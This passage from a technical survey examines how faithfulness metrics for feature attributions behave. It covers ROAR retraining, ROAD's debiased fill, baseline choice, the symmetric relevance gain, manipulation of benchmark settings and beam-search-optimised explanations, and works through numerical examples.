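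| Ranking | ImageNet, 10% removed | ImageNet, 90% removed | Food-101, 90% removed | Birdsnap, 90% removed | ImageNet, top 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.7 | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 72.9 | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 | 67.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 | 70.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.3 | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
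| SmoothGrad | 71.3 | 64.9 | 69.2 | 47.7 | 67.0 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 69.7 | 15.5 | 25.0 | 5.2 | 62.4 |
| VarGrad | 69.7 | 14.9 | 23.9 | 5.2 | 62.1 |

Hooker and colleagues report that gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random order at every fraction, although their detailed results show guided backpropagation slightly ahead of random at 10% on all three datasets. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random.

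The finding that the three basic methods do no better than random depends on how one treats the sign of the scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed score, which puts strong evidence against the class at the bottom. When they squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by absolute size, all three did slightly better than random.

### What a retrained model can't show

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they test isn't the model that produced the attributions, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes from the difference between the models that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, not which features one particular model uses.

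The reply is weaker when accuracy does not drop. Suppose two features always have the same value and the model uses only feature 1. A faithful attribution ranks feature 1 first. When ROAR removes feature 1 and retrains, the new model learns to use feature 2, so accuracy stays the same, as it would if feature 1 were useless. Hooker and colleagues recognise this limitation and remove several different fractions of the features, so that a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last copy has been removed. But before that drop, the faithful attribution gets no credit for identifying the copy the model used.

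Images contain a lot of such redundancy. In a ROAR test on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order given by integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP. Either poor rankings or redundant pixels could explain this.

The difference between the data and the model even affects the artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining. It has 16 features, of which only four contain a signal about the label:

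x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label depending on whether z > 0.

Here, a is zero for the other 12 features, η is noise that all 16 share, and ε is separate noise for each feature. A ranking that puts the 12 features first is supposed to be the worst possible. Accuracy falls quickly when the tester removes them without retraining the model, but with retraining it stays level until all 12 are gone. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only ROAR correctly identifies the ranking as bad.

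However, the original model probably uses those 12 features. They contain the shared noise, so a least-squares model can use them to subtract that noise from the other four. For example, let x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n and x₃ = n, where s is the signal and n is noise with a mean of zero. A model that computes x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2 recovers s exactly. If the tester replaces x₂ with zero, the output becomes s + n/2, so this model gets worse without feature 2. A model retrained without feature 2 can compute x₁ − x₃ and still recover s exactly. A faithfulness test should measure how much the original model depends on feature 2, even though the label can be predicted without it.

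ROAR also measures accuracy, while an attribution usually explains the score of one class. Wang and Wang point out that, even in a linear model, the feature that most affects a class's score may not be the one that most affects accuracy. Suppose class A has the score 4x₁ + 2x₂ and class B has the score 4x₁ + 1. For the input (1, 1), A wins by 6 to 5. Removing feature 1 lowers A's score the most but leaves A ahead by 2 to 1, while removing feature 2 makes B win by 5 to 4. An attribution that correctly ranks feature 1 highest for class A would do badly on accuracy.

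Another obstacle is the amount of training required. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 runs to compare eight methods at five fractions, three times each, and did not repeat the comparison on ImageNet because it would have taken too much compute.

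### How the mask can reveal the class

On ImageNet, a network retrained on only the top tenth of pixels by integrated gradients reached 70.4% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for the bottom tenth and 63.5% for a random tenth. If the ranking separated useful pixels from useless ones, the bottom tenth should have scored lower than the random tenth, but it scored higher. This may be partly because the scores are signed, so the bottom tenth includes strong evidence against the class.

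But signs can't explain why accuracy with guided backpropagation on Birdsnap rose from 55.5% with half of the pixels removed to 59.8% with 90% removed. The pixels that remain at 90% are a subset of those that remain at 50%, so their values can't contain more information about the bird. The positions of the grey pixels may have supplied the extra information.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. For example, the class might be "left" or "right", depending on where an object is. A good attribution marks the object, and the tester paints it grey. A retrained network can still predict the class from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

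They describe the effect with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand side is the information about the class in the altered image, which limits how accurate a retrained network can be. For example, if there are two equally common classes and the altered image carries half a bit of information about the class, the best possible classifier has an accuracy between 75% and about 89%. On the right-hand side, I(C; x′ | M) is the information the altered image adds for someone who already knows the mask, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the mask alone, and I(C; M | x′) is what the mask would add for someone who has already seen the altered image.

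In the left-or-right task, if the background contains no information about the class, the image adds no information about the class beyond what the mask gives, so the first term is 0. The mask reveals the class completely, so the second term is 1 bit. If the fill is grey, the mask is readable from the image, so the last term is 0. The total is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and a retrained network can be right every time. If the fill is undetectable, the last term is 1 bit and the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the network can only guess.

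Rong and colleagues then trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10 images. With masks from integrated gradients combined with SmoothGrad, it classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full images. Another small network could identify which pixels had been filled with a fixed colour almost without error. So the masks contained a lot of information about the class, and the fixed colour made them easy to detect.

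### Filling the gaps instead of retraining

Their remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), replaces removed pixels with values that are hard to recognise as replacements. It assumes that each removed pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal neighbours. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.8 and the diagonal neighbours 0.5, the pixel becomes 4/6 × 0.8 + 4/12 × 0.5 = 0.7. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to detect the averages. However, a fill that looks natural may also restore some of the removed information.

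Since the filled images look less strange, Rong and colleagues expected that the original network could handle them without retraining. They ranked eight attribution methods under different versions of the test and calculated the rank correlations between the results:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10, fixed colour | CIFAR-10, linear fill | Food-101, fixed colour | Food-101, linear fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
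| Most against least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most against least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| With against without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With against without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With the linear fill, retraining barely changed the ranking of methods on either dataset. Skipping it cut the time to evaluate one method on CIFAR-10 from 65 minutes with ROAR to 33 seconds with ROAD.

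The evidence for better agreement between the two removal orders is mixed. Agreement rose sharply on CIFAR-10, but without retraining, which is how ROAD works, it fell from 0.32 to −0.03 on Food-101. Rong and colleagues attribute the drop to curves so close together that small differences change the ranking. They also note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method could be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

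Leaked class information may not be the main cause of the disagreement either. Rong and colleagues also filled the gaps with a generative network, whose fills were the hardest to detect. If leakage were the main cause, these fills should have produced the best agreement. On CIFAR-10, agreement was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. However, the network sometimes invented details, such as new markings on a dog, which could have affected the rankings.

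The network can still mishandle the filled images even when the rankings are similar. For integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, the original network's accuracy after half the pixels were removed was 15% with the fixed colour and 46% with the linear fill. A network retrained on the linearly filled images reached 68%, so retraining eliminated 22 percentage points of the drop under ROAD. The high correlations suggest that this remaining confusion affects most attribution methods about equally, which is enough for ranking them but not for interpreting the size of a drop.

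### Why blurry maps do well

The pattern of removed pixels affects the results even with retraining or a better fill. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two kinds of random removal, scattered pixels and a single rectangle at a random position. With half of each image removed, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28% for rectangles. With 90% removed, they reached 62% and 5%. Neither kind of removal uses the model, so the whole difference comes from the pattern of removed pixels.

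The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may partly reflect the shape of the areas they remove. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods spread their pixels more widely. The random control consisted of scattered pixels, which any method that removes a compact area can easily beat. This pattern may also explain why the two methods did slightly worse than random on ImageNet when only the top tenth of pixels remained, since a compact tenth shows just one part of the picture while a random tenth gives a coarse view of the whole.

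Consistent with this, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had earlier reported that smoothing its attribution maps improved their ROAR result to about the level of Grad-CAM, whose maps are naturally smooth.

Song and colleagues tested this by blurring attribution maps with two simple filters and comparing the accuracy before and after, for nine kinds of map, three datasets and three removal fractions. Depending on the filter, blurring improved the average result in 74 or 76 of the 81 ROAR comparisons and in 76 or 78 of the 81 ROAD comparisons, though some improvements were small. Among the squared maps without added blurring, a map's total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values differ, accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy.

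They argue that these improvements can't reflect better knowledge of the model. The filters use only the map, not the model or the image, so by the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, they can't add information about the model. That is correct, but it doesn't prove that a blurred map is no more faithful than the original. Reversing the order of all pixels preserves all the information in the ranking, yet it turns the best attribution into the worst. Blurring could improve the order by removing noise. The random rectangles are stronger evidence, because they contain no information about the model before or after filtering.

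Song and colleagues recommend reporting total variation alongside ROAR and ROAD scores. A random map as smooth as the attribution would also be a useful control. If the attribution doesn't score better than the random map, its score probably comes from its shape.

### Preparing the model for missing features

Another approach is to train the model on inputs with missing features, as *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase and colleagues, 2021) proposes for text classifiers, using masked inputs. Earlier evaluations mostly deleted words or replaced them with fixed values that the model had never seen used to represent missing words. Hase and colleagues argue that such tests make explanations misleading. A reader who learns that removing a word lowered the probability will assume that the word was evidence, even if the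 probability fell because the gap confused the model.

Unlike ROAR, this approach tests the same model that it explains. But the developer has to choose it before training, so it doesn't help with a model already in use. Training on text with gaps may also change which words the model relies on.

Similar problems arise with models that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. An explanation here is usually a subgraph S of the whole graph G, and researchers evaluate it with two fidelity scores:

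fidelity⁺ = f(G) − f(G without S), where higher is better,

fidelity⁻ = f(G) − f(S alone), where lower is better.

These are the graph versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and they likewise ignore any ranking within S. Removing all of S can leave disconnected fragments, and S alone may be much smaller than any graph in the training data.

Robust fidelity, proposed by Zheng and colleagues, keeps the altered graphs closer to the original. The tester removes only a random part of S to calculate fidelity⁺, and keeps S plus a random part of the remaining graph to calculate fidelity⁻. The tester then averages each score over many draws.

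Removing only a random part of each explanation can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 if edge a or edge b is present, plus 0.4 if edge c is present. Removing both a and b lowers the output by 0.6, and removing c lowers it by 0.4, so the explanation {a, b} has higher fidelity⁺ than {c}. Now suppose the tester removes each edge of the explanation independently with probability 0.3. Both a and b are removed in only 9% of draws, so the output drops by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.12 for c. The explanation {c} now scores higher because partial removal usually leaves a or b in place, and either one is enough to preserve the 0.6.

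*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2025) combines limited random removal with fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further on inputs with random parts missing. Because these parts are chosen at random and not by an attribution, the model can't learn to infer the class from an attribution's masks, as it can in ROAR. The same fine-tuned model can also be used to evaluate every attribution method.

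The fine-tuned copy may still differ from the model being explained. Suppose again that two features always have the same value and the model uses only feature 1. Fine-tuning with randomly removed features encourages the copy to use both, since either one might be missing. Removing feature 1 then affects the copy less than the original, so the faithful attribution scores worse than it should.

Comparing the two models on ordinary inputs wouldn't reveal the change. When the features are equal, a model that uses feature 1 gives the same output as a model that uses the average of both. The models differ only on inputs where the features differ, and every such input is unlike the training data.

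## How the replacement value decides which method wins

Even if a model handled every altered input perfectly, the correct ranking would still depend on what replaces the missing features. Take the linear model f = x₁ + 3x₂ and the input (4, 1), for which the output is 7. Replacing feature j with a baseline value bⱼ lowers the output by

cⱼ = wⱼ (xⱼ − bⱼ),

where wⱼ is the feature's weight. With the baseline (0, 0), the contributions are 4 and 3, so a correct attribution ranks feature 1 first. With the baseline (3, −1), they are 1 and 6, and feature 2 belongs first. The features don't interact and the model behaves the same way on every input, so neither result is a measurement error. A ranking is correct only relative to a baseline.

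The model outputs 0 on both baselines, so checking its output doesn't settle which one to use, but the purpose of the explanation might. For example, if the model scores loan applicants and (3, −1) is the average applicant, the second ranking explains why this applicant scored above the average.

Hama and colleagues call the choice of baseline a policy, and think a good one depends on the study's goals. They say zero would be a bad baseline for blood sugar. They also describe how two baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about one image. If altering a few pixels changes the classifier's answer, a deletion test that uses the altered image as its baseline shows that a few pixels decide the class, while an insertion test that starts from a blurred image may show that many do. Both results are correct because each test compares the image with a different baseline.

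A constant replacement colour leaves pixels that already have that colour unchanged. With a black baseline, for example, an attribution gets no credit for ranking black pixels highly, however much the model relies on them.

### Eleven baselines on one network

Tomsett and colleagues got different winners with two replacement colours, and *Back to the Baseline* examines the same effect on a larger scale. The team scored attribution methods on a ResNet50 network and ImageNet photographs, using 11 baselines:

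- five plain fills: zero, the dataset's mean or median colour, the image's own mean colour, and a random colour;
- uniform or Gaussian noise;
- the removed pixels themselves, shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- two fills that scramble the image's frequency components, either their strength or their phase.

The paper mentions more than 15 methods and more than 2,000 images, but elsewhere gives a total of 14,000 explanations. Applying 15 methods to each of 2,000 images would produce 30,000.

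On the ResNet50, the ranking of methods by deletion changed considerably from one baseline to the next, while the ranking by insertion was much steadier. On a vision transformer, with nine baselines, the deletion ranking was equally unstable and the insertion ranking was less steady than on the ResNet50.

The team does not conclude that insertion is the better test. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. For deletion, 80% of the score came from a few steps at which the image was still close to that data. Their plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the steady insertion rankings is that the same methods are always quickest to turn the artificial starting image into something the network can recognise.

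The 80% figures also show only where the area under the curve lies, but the ranking of two methods depends on where their curves differ. Suppose the output during deletion is 1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0 for one method and 1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0 for another. The first two values make up 86% and 90% of the totals, but they are the same for both methods, so the whole difference comes from the third value, when half of the image is gone. Deletion rankings may therefore depend on unusual images more than the 80% figures suggest.

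### Which methods are optimal for a linear model

*Back to the Baseline* also offers a mathematical argument that the baseline decides the winner. In a linear model, many attribution methods reduce to one of two formulas:

- The plain gradient and SmoothGrad give feature j the score wⱼ.
- Gradient × input gives it wⱼxⱼ. Occlusion and integrated gradients do the same if their own baseline is zero, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the order. RISE gives half of wⱼxⱼ plus a constant that is the same for every feature.

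By the first proposition, the second group of methods gets the best possible deletion score if the tester replaces features with zero. This is because the formula for cⱼ then gives contributions of exactly wⱼxⱼ, and removing the largest contributions first is the best order for an additive model.

The second proposition concerns a tester who adds random noise, uniform between 0 and 1, to a feature instead of replacing it. According to the paper, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad get the best deletion score in this case, and a corollary extends both results to insertion.

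The second proposition has the wrong sign. Noise between 0 and 1 averages ½, so adding it to feature j changes the output by +½wⱼ on average. In the two-feature model, the gradient ranks feature 2 first, and adding noise to that feature raises the output from 7 to 8.5, whereas starting with feature 1 raises it only to 7.5. Both orders end at 9. Since a lower output is better in deletion, the best order starts with the smallest weight, and the gradient's order is the worst possible. The mistake in the proof concerns a sum in which features perturbed earlier have larger multipliers. By the rearrangement inequality, putting the largest weights first maximises this sum, rather than minimising it as stated. The same error affects the corollary for insertion.

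The table shows the average contributions in the two-feature model under several kinds of removal.

| What the tester does to a removed feature | c₁ | c₂ | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces it with 0 | 4 | 3 | 1, 2 |
| Replaces it with its value in (3, −1) | 1 | 6 | 2, 1 |
| Replaces it with noise between 0 and 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1, 2 |
| Subtracts noise between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2, 1 |
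| Adds noise between −½ and ½ | 0 | 0 | tie |

The proposition would be correct for subtracted noise. If the noise averages zero, the output of a linear model doesn't change on average, so every order is equally good. The third row corresponds to the paper's experiments, in which noise replaces the pixels. The contribution is then wⱼ(xⱼ − ½), which matches neither group of methods in general.

The broader conclusion is still correct despite the error. Even in a linear model, changing how features are removed can reverse the best removal order. For the input (1, 1), it is best to remove feature 2 first with a zero baseline, but feature 1 first with added noise.

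Integrated gradients and occlusion also need a baseline. If they use (3, −1), they give the scores 1 and 6, which rank the features correctly for a test with that baseline but incorrectly for a test with zeros. A method therefore has an advantage in any test that uses the same baseline.

### A baseline made for the model

*Back to the Baseline* argues that a baseline should remove information while keeping the altered image close to the training images. It measures the first property by how far the network's raw class scores fall as the baseline replaces more of the image, and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. Among the existing baselines, those that removed more information also produced more unusual images.

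However, the two measurements may not be independent. If an image's raw scores fall because the network mishandles strange images, the image counts both as having little information left and as being far from the training data. This overlap could explain part of the trade-off.

Once every pixel in an image has been replaced, the network should not favor any class. The team tested such images with eight baselines, and for most of them the network still predicted some class confidently. An image that looks empty to a person can therefore still produce a confident prediction.

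Generative models can fill a gap with realistic content, but according to the paper, that content may restore the evidence that was removed. Suppose a classifier recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, the tester removes it, and the generative model paints new snow based on the snow that remains. The classifier's output barely changes, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score. In another of the paper's examples, removing two very different sets of pixels leads to almost the same reconstruction, which would give both attributions the same deletion score.

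The proposed alternative is an image computed for each network. An optimisation procedure searches for an image that makes every activation in the layer before the output as close to zero as possible, so that the class scores depend only on constants in the final layer. To keep the image fairly natural, the procedure fixes the strength of each frequency to the dataset's average and adjusts only the phases:

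minimise over φ: ‖ h( F⁻¹( r·e^{iφ} ) ) ‖²,

where h is the network up to that layer, r holds the average strengths, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ turns frequencies back into an image. The resulting images differ greatly between networks, depending on the architecture, the training data and the way developers varied the training images.

This baseline achieved a better trade-off than the existing ones, removing information more efficiently while staying closer to the training data. Part of this improvement follows from the procedure's design, which directly minimises the activations from which the network computes its class scores. This minimisation applies only to the complete baseline image, but most steps of a deletion test use a mixture of the baseline and the original. The evidence also doesn't show whether deletion tests rank attribution methods more accurately with the new baseline.

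An absence of activation also does not identify a single baseline. In the two-feature model, the output is zero wherever x₁ + 3x₂ = 0, including at (0, 0) and (3, −1), which lead to opposite rankings. A deep network could likewise have many images with almost no activation, and the team acknowledges that the optimisation may not find the best one.

### Combining both directions of removal

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, looked for a score that makes the choice of baseline less important. They compared six attributions and a random order on 100 ImageNet images under 40 set-ups, which combined:

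- five fills: the dataset's mean colour, content from a random training image, a colour from the image itself, simple inpainting from neighbouring pixels, and a diffusion model (a generative model that paints realistic content);
- four sizes of region, from 25 to 5,000 regions per image;
- two ResNet50 networks with different training procedures.

Removing the most relevant regions first produced 17 different rankings across the 40 set-ups, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. For example, when the removed regions were filled with content from training images, integrated gradients came first of three methods in the most-relevant-first test and last in the least-relevant-first test. Filling them with the diffusion model reversed both results.

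Blücher and colleagues explain such conflicts with the average output under random removal, R. If a fill disrupts the network badly, R is low. The output then falls quickly in any order, which leaves little room for a good ranking to make it fall faster. If R is high, there is little room for a good ranking to keep the output higher when the least relevant regions go first. Let M be the average output over the most-relevant-first curve and L the average over the least-relevant-first curve. The gains over a random order are

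most relevant first: R − M, which can be at most R;

least relevant first: L − R, which can be at most 1 − R.

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is their sum:

SRG = (R − M) + (L − R) = L − M.

R cancels out, and the maximum is 1 for any replacement value. SRG is the same measure as ABPC, from Samek's team. Blücher and colleagues mention ABPC and say that later papers did not adopt it.

Subtracting R doesn't change the ranking within a set-up, so any extra consistency must come from adding the two directions. The experiments support this: the methods' most-relevant-first curves were further apart when R was high (a correlation of 0.88), and their least-relevant-first curves were further apart when R was low (−0.92). When one direction hardly separates the methods, most of the difference between them therefore comes from the other.

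SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and these differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The score of a single method also varied less across the 40 set-ups. For LRP, the variance was 0.0110 for the gain in the first direction, 0.0128 for the gain in the second and 0.0005 for SRG. A large reduction is unsurprising because R varies between set-ups and only SRG leaves it out. The lower variance still makes averages over set-ups more meaningful.

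The fill affected R most, well ahead of the number of regions, the network and the shape of the regions. The network still mattered. One of the two ResNet50s made confident predictions even when plain colour covered much of the image, apparently because its training had included heavily altered images. This agrees with the finding in *Back to the Baseline* that what counts as an empty image depends on the network.

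Blücher and colleagues also measured how much a method gains by using the same fill as the test. In a test that used simple inpainting, Shapley values had an SRG of 0.47 when computed with the same fill and 0.40 when computed with the mean colour. LRP, the best method not based on removing features, had 0.35. Sharing the fill helped, but Shapley values beat LRP even without it. Ranking by absolute instead of signed scores had a larger effect on gradient × input, raising its SRG from 0.05 to 0.19.

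The two papers interpret a high output after removal in opposite ways. Blücher and colleagues take a high R to mean that the network can still use what remains of the image, so the fill is reliable. They found the highest R with the diffusion model. *Back to the Baseline* takes an output that stays high to mean that the fill has failed to remove information. R alone can't distinguish these cases, because it would be high whether the diffusion model replaced irrelevant regions harmlessly or kept painting the snow back in.

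*Back to the Baseline* retested SRG with 12 methods and ten baselines on a ResNet50 and found that its rankings still depended on the baseline. The appendix describes SRG as no more stable than deletion or insertion, which is puzzling because the paper had found insertion fairly stable on this network. The team attributes the different result to the earlier tests lacking baselines that remove information strongly. That may be part of the reason, but those tests did include content from other training images, which made the network's confidence fall steeply. The retest also compared twice as many methods, so many more pairs could change places. In addition, Blücher and colleagues measured probabilities, while *Back to the Baseline* defines its scores with raw class scores.

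Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because two baselines can have different correct rankings. In the two-feature model, ranking feature 1 first has an SRG of 0.5 with the baseline (0, 0) and −2.5 with the baseline (3, −1). SRG corrects for how far the output falls in a random order, but it can't remove a disagreement about which ranking is correct.

### Choosing settings to favour a method

If reasonable settings lead to different winners, a researcher can try several and report the most flattering one. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) measured how much a researcher could gain by doing this. Their first example uses MNIST digits and the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. In this example, "saliency" means the gradient-based method that other papers call sensitivity analysis.

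| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Saliency wins when pixels are replaced with noise, and LRP wins when they are blurred. Both replacements are common in published work, so a reader who saw only one of these columns would have no reason to doubt its ranking.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched through all 18 combinations of three settings: the fill (uniform noise, Gaussian noise or blur), the number of pixels removed per step (three values), and whether to normalise the attribution scores first. Normalising should not affect an order-based metric unless it changes the order of the scores, for example by taking absolute values.

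One search was for the settings that gave a single method its best score. On MNIST, where lower scores are better, this reduced LRP's score from 25.20 to 7.86, saliency's from 20.23 to 6.80 and KernelSHAP's from 23.94 to 8.01. All three improved by about two thirds, so this tuning would mislead readers mainly if a researcher did it for a new method and left its competitors at the usual settings.

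The other search used the same settings for all three methods to find the largest advantage for one of them. The table shows which method had the best score before and after. FashionMNIST contains pictures of clothing, and PneumoniaMNIST contains chest X-rays.

| Dataset | Usual settings | Settings chosen for LRP | Settings chosen for saliency | Settings chosen for KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
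| MNIST | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On the X-rays, any of the three methods could win. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, saliency won every time, although the settings chosen for KernelSHAP reduced its deficit on ImageNet from 3.79 to 0.45. The search maximised the difference in scores rather than rank, so it could have missed settings that would have changed the winner.

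Some of the large changes in score probably have nothing to do with the explanations. On MNIST, the settings chosen for KernelSHAP cut all three scores roughly in half, to 12.07, 9.72 and 11.53, and left the order unchanged. This would happen if the area is a sum over steps and the tester removes twice as many pixels at each step. Dividing by the number of steps, as the AOPC does, would remove most of this effect. Most of the narrowing of saliency's lead on ImageNet would remain, because the lead also shrank as a share of saliency's score, from about 3% to 0.6%.

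As a safeguard, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. The tester ranks the M methods under every combination of settings, from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, and averages:

mean resilience rank = (1/|A|) Σₐ rankₐ / M,

where A is the set of combinations. For a score where lower is better, a lower mean rank is better too. Over all four datasets, LRP had 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The gap between the first two is small compared with their standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31.

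Saliency's last place is hard to reconcile with the table above, where it had the best score in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Either it did badly under many of the settings that the paper doesn't list individually, or the ranks contain an error. At least one mean rank is probably wrong, because with three methods and no ties, the mean ranks for a dataset must add up to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91.

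Averaging makes it harder to benefit from a single convenient setting, but someone still has to choose which settings to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen set could make manipulation easier. They also note that the method takes a lot of computation and that the ranks depend on which attribution methods are compared. They propose a public database of results so that researchers can share the work.

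Averaging ranks over many settings treats the differences between settings as noise. That makes sense for the number of pixels per step, but it makes less sense for the baseline. In the two-feature model, the two possible feature orders tie when their ranks are averaged over the baselines (0, 0) and (3, −1), although each order is correct for one baseline and wrong for the other.

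## Explanations optimised for the metric

A researcher can keep a metric's settings fixed and search for the explanation with the best score. For an order-based metric, the search only has to cover the possible feature orders, not every possible list of attribution scores. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, call a metric solvable if one can find the explanation that maximises it. They ask why, if such a metric measures explanation quality, anyone would use LIME or SHAP, which don't aim for the best score.

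Some metrics can be optimised without a search. Occlusion scores each word by how much the output drops when that word alone is removed, so its scores have a perfect rank correlation with those drops for any model. Zhou and Shah use beam search to optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and Edin and colleagues later used it to find the limits of the AOPC.

Their target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, each averaged over the full curve. This equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. It also equals the ABPC, because they delete words in the same way for both metrics.

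They tested the search on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier and sentences from SST, which average 19 words. The last column comes from a separate test described below.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Difference | Planted words found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 0.79 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 0.77 |
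| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 0.65 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 0.20 |

The search took 4.37 seconds with a beam of 100, compared with 4.75 for LIME. A beam of 1 took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

Zhou and Shah then looked for signs of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once people optimise for it. They shuffled the rankings with random noise, reasoning that an order that exploits quirks of particular incomplete sentences should quickly lose its advantage. The searched order lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but still scored highest. It also changed the predicted label with the fewest removals (25.2% of words, against 28.1% for LIME), but that test removes words in the same order as comprehensiveness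 does, so it adds little independent evidence.

The planted words are a better check. Zhou and Shah gave the texts random labels, then added words or sentences, or replaced common words, in a way that revealed the label. A model can do well on such data only by using the planted words. The last column of the table gives the share of planted words that each method ranked at the top, averaged over six versions of the test. Beam search found no more of them than LIME did, although it scored clearly higher on the metric. The plain gradient found more than integrated gradients did, although its score on the metric was less than half as high.

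The averages combine cases with different results. Beam search was the most accurate method (0.92, against 0.84 for LIME) when only one class had an added sentence, because deleting that sentence leaves a normal text of the other class. It did worse than LIME (0.67 against 0.72) when both classes had one. Deleting the sentence then leaves a text that belongs to neither class, for which the model's output is less informative.

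The search also returns only an order, so a reader can't tell whether the top word matters slightly more or much more than the next. Zhou and Shah acknowledge this, but argue that researchers have hardly studied whether attribution sizes are useful, that popular software shows only the top words by default, and that the common metrics ignore sizes. The last reason is weak, because readers may need the sizes even if the metrics ignore them.

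### When one ranking can be best at every size

The sets that a ranking selects are nested, each containing the smaller ones, so it can be optimal at every size only if the model's best sets are nested too. They often aren't. Take

f = max(x₁·x₂, 0.6·x₃),

with the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0. The best single feature is x₃, which gives an output of 0.6, while x₁ or x₂ alone gives 0. The best pair is x₁ and x₂, which gives 1. The best pair doesn't contain the best single feature, so no ranking can include both sets.

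| Order | Output with the top 1, 2 and 3 features | Insertion area | Output without the top 1, 2 and 3 features | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.6, 0.6, 1 | 0.733 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.667 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.400 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0.533 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.200 |

The order 3, 1, 2 has the best insertion area, although the order 1, 2, 3 starts with a better pair. Choosing the best set separately at each size would give outputs of 0.6, 1 and 1, an average of 0.867, which no order can reach.

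The winning order also starts with x₃, which made no difference to the prediction. With x₁ and x₂ present, the output is 1 whether or not x₃ is present. Feature 3 is a good choice if only one feature can be kept, but it is a poor explanation of what produced this output, which is probably what a physician reading the top word of an explanation wants to know.

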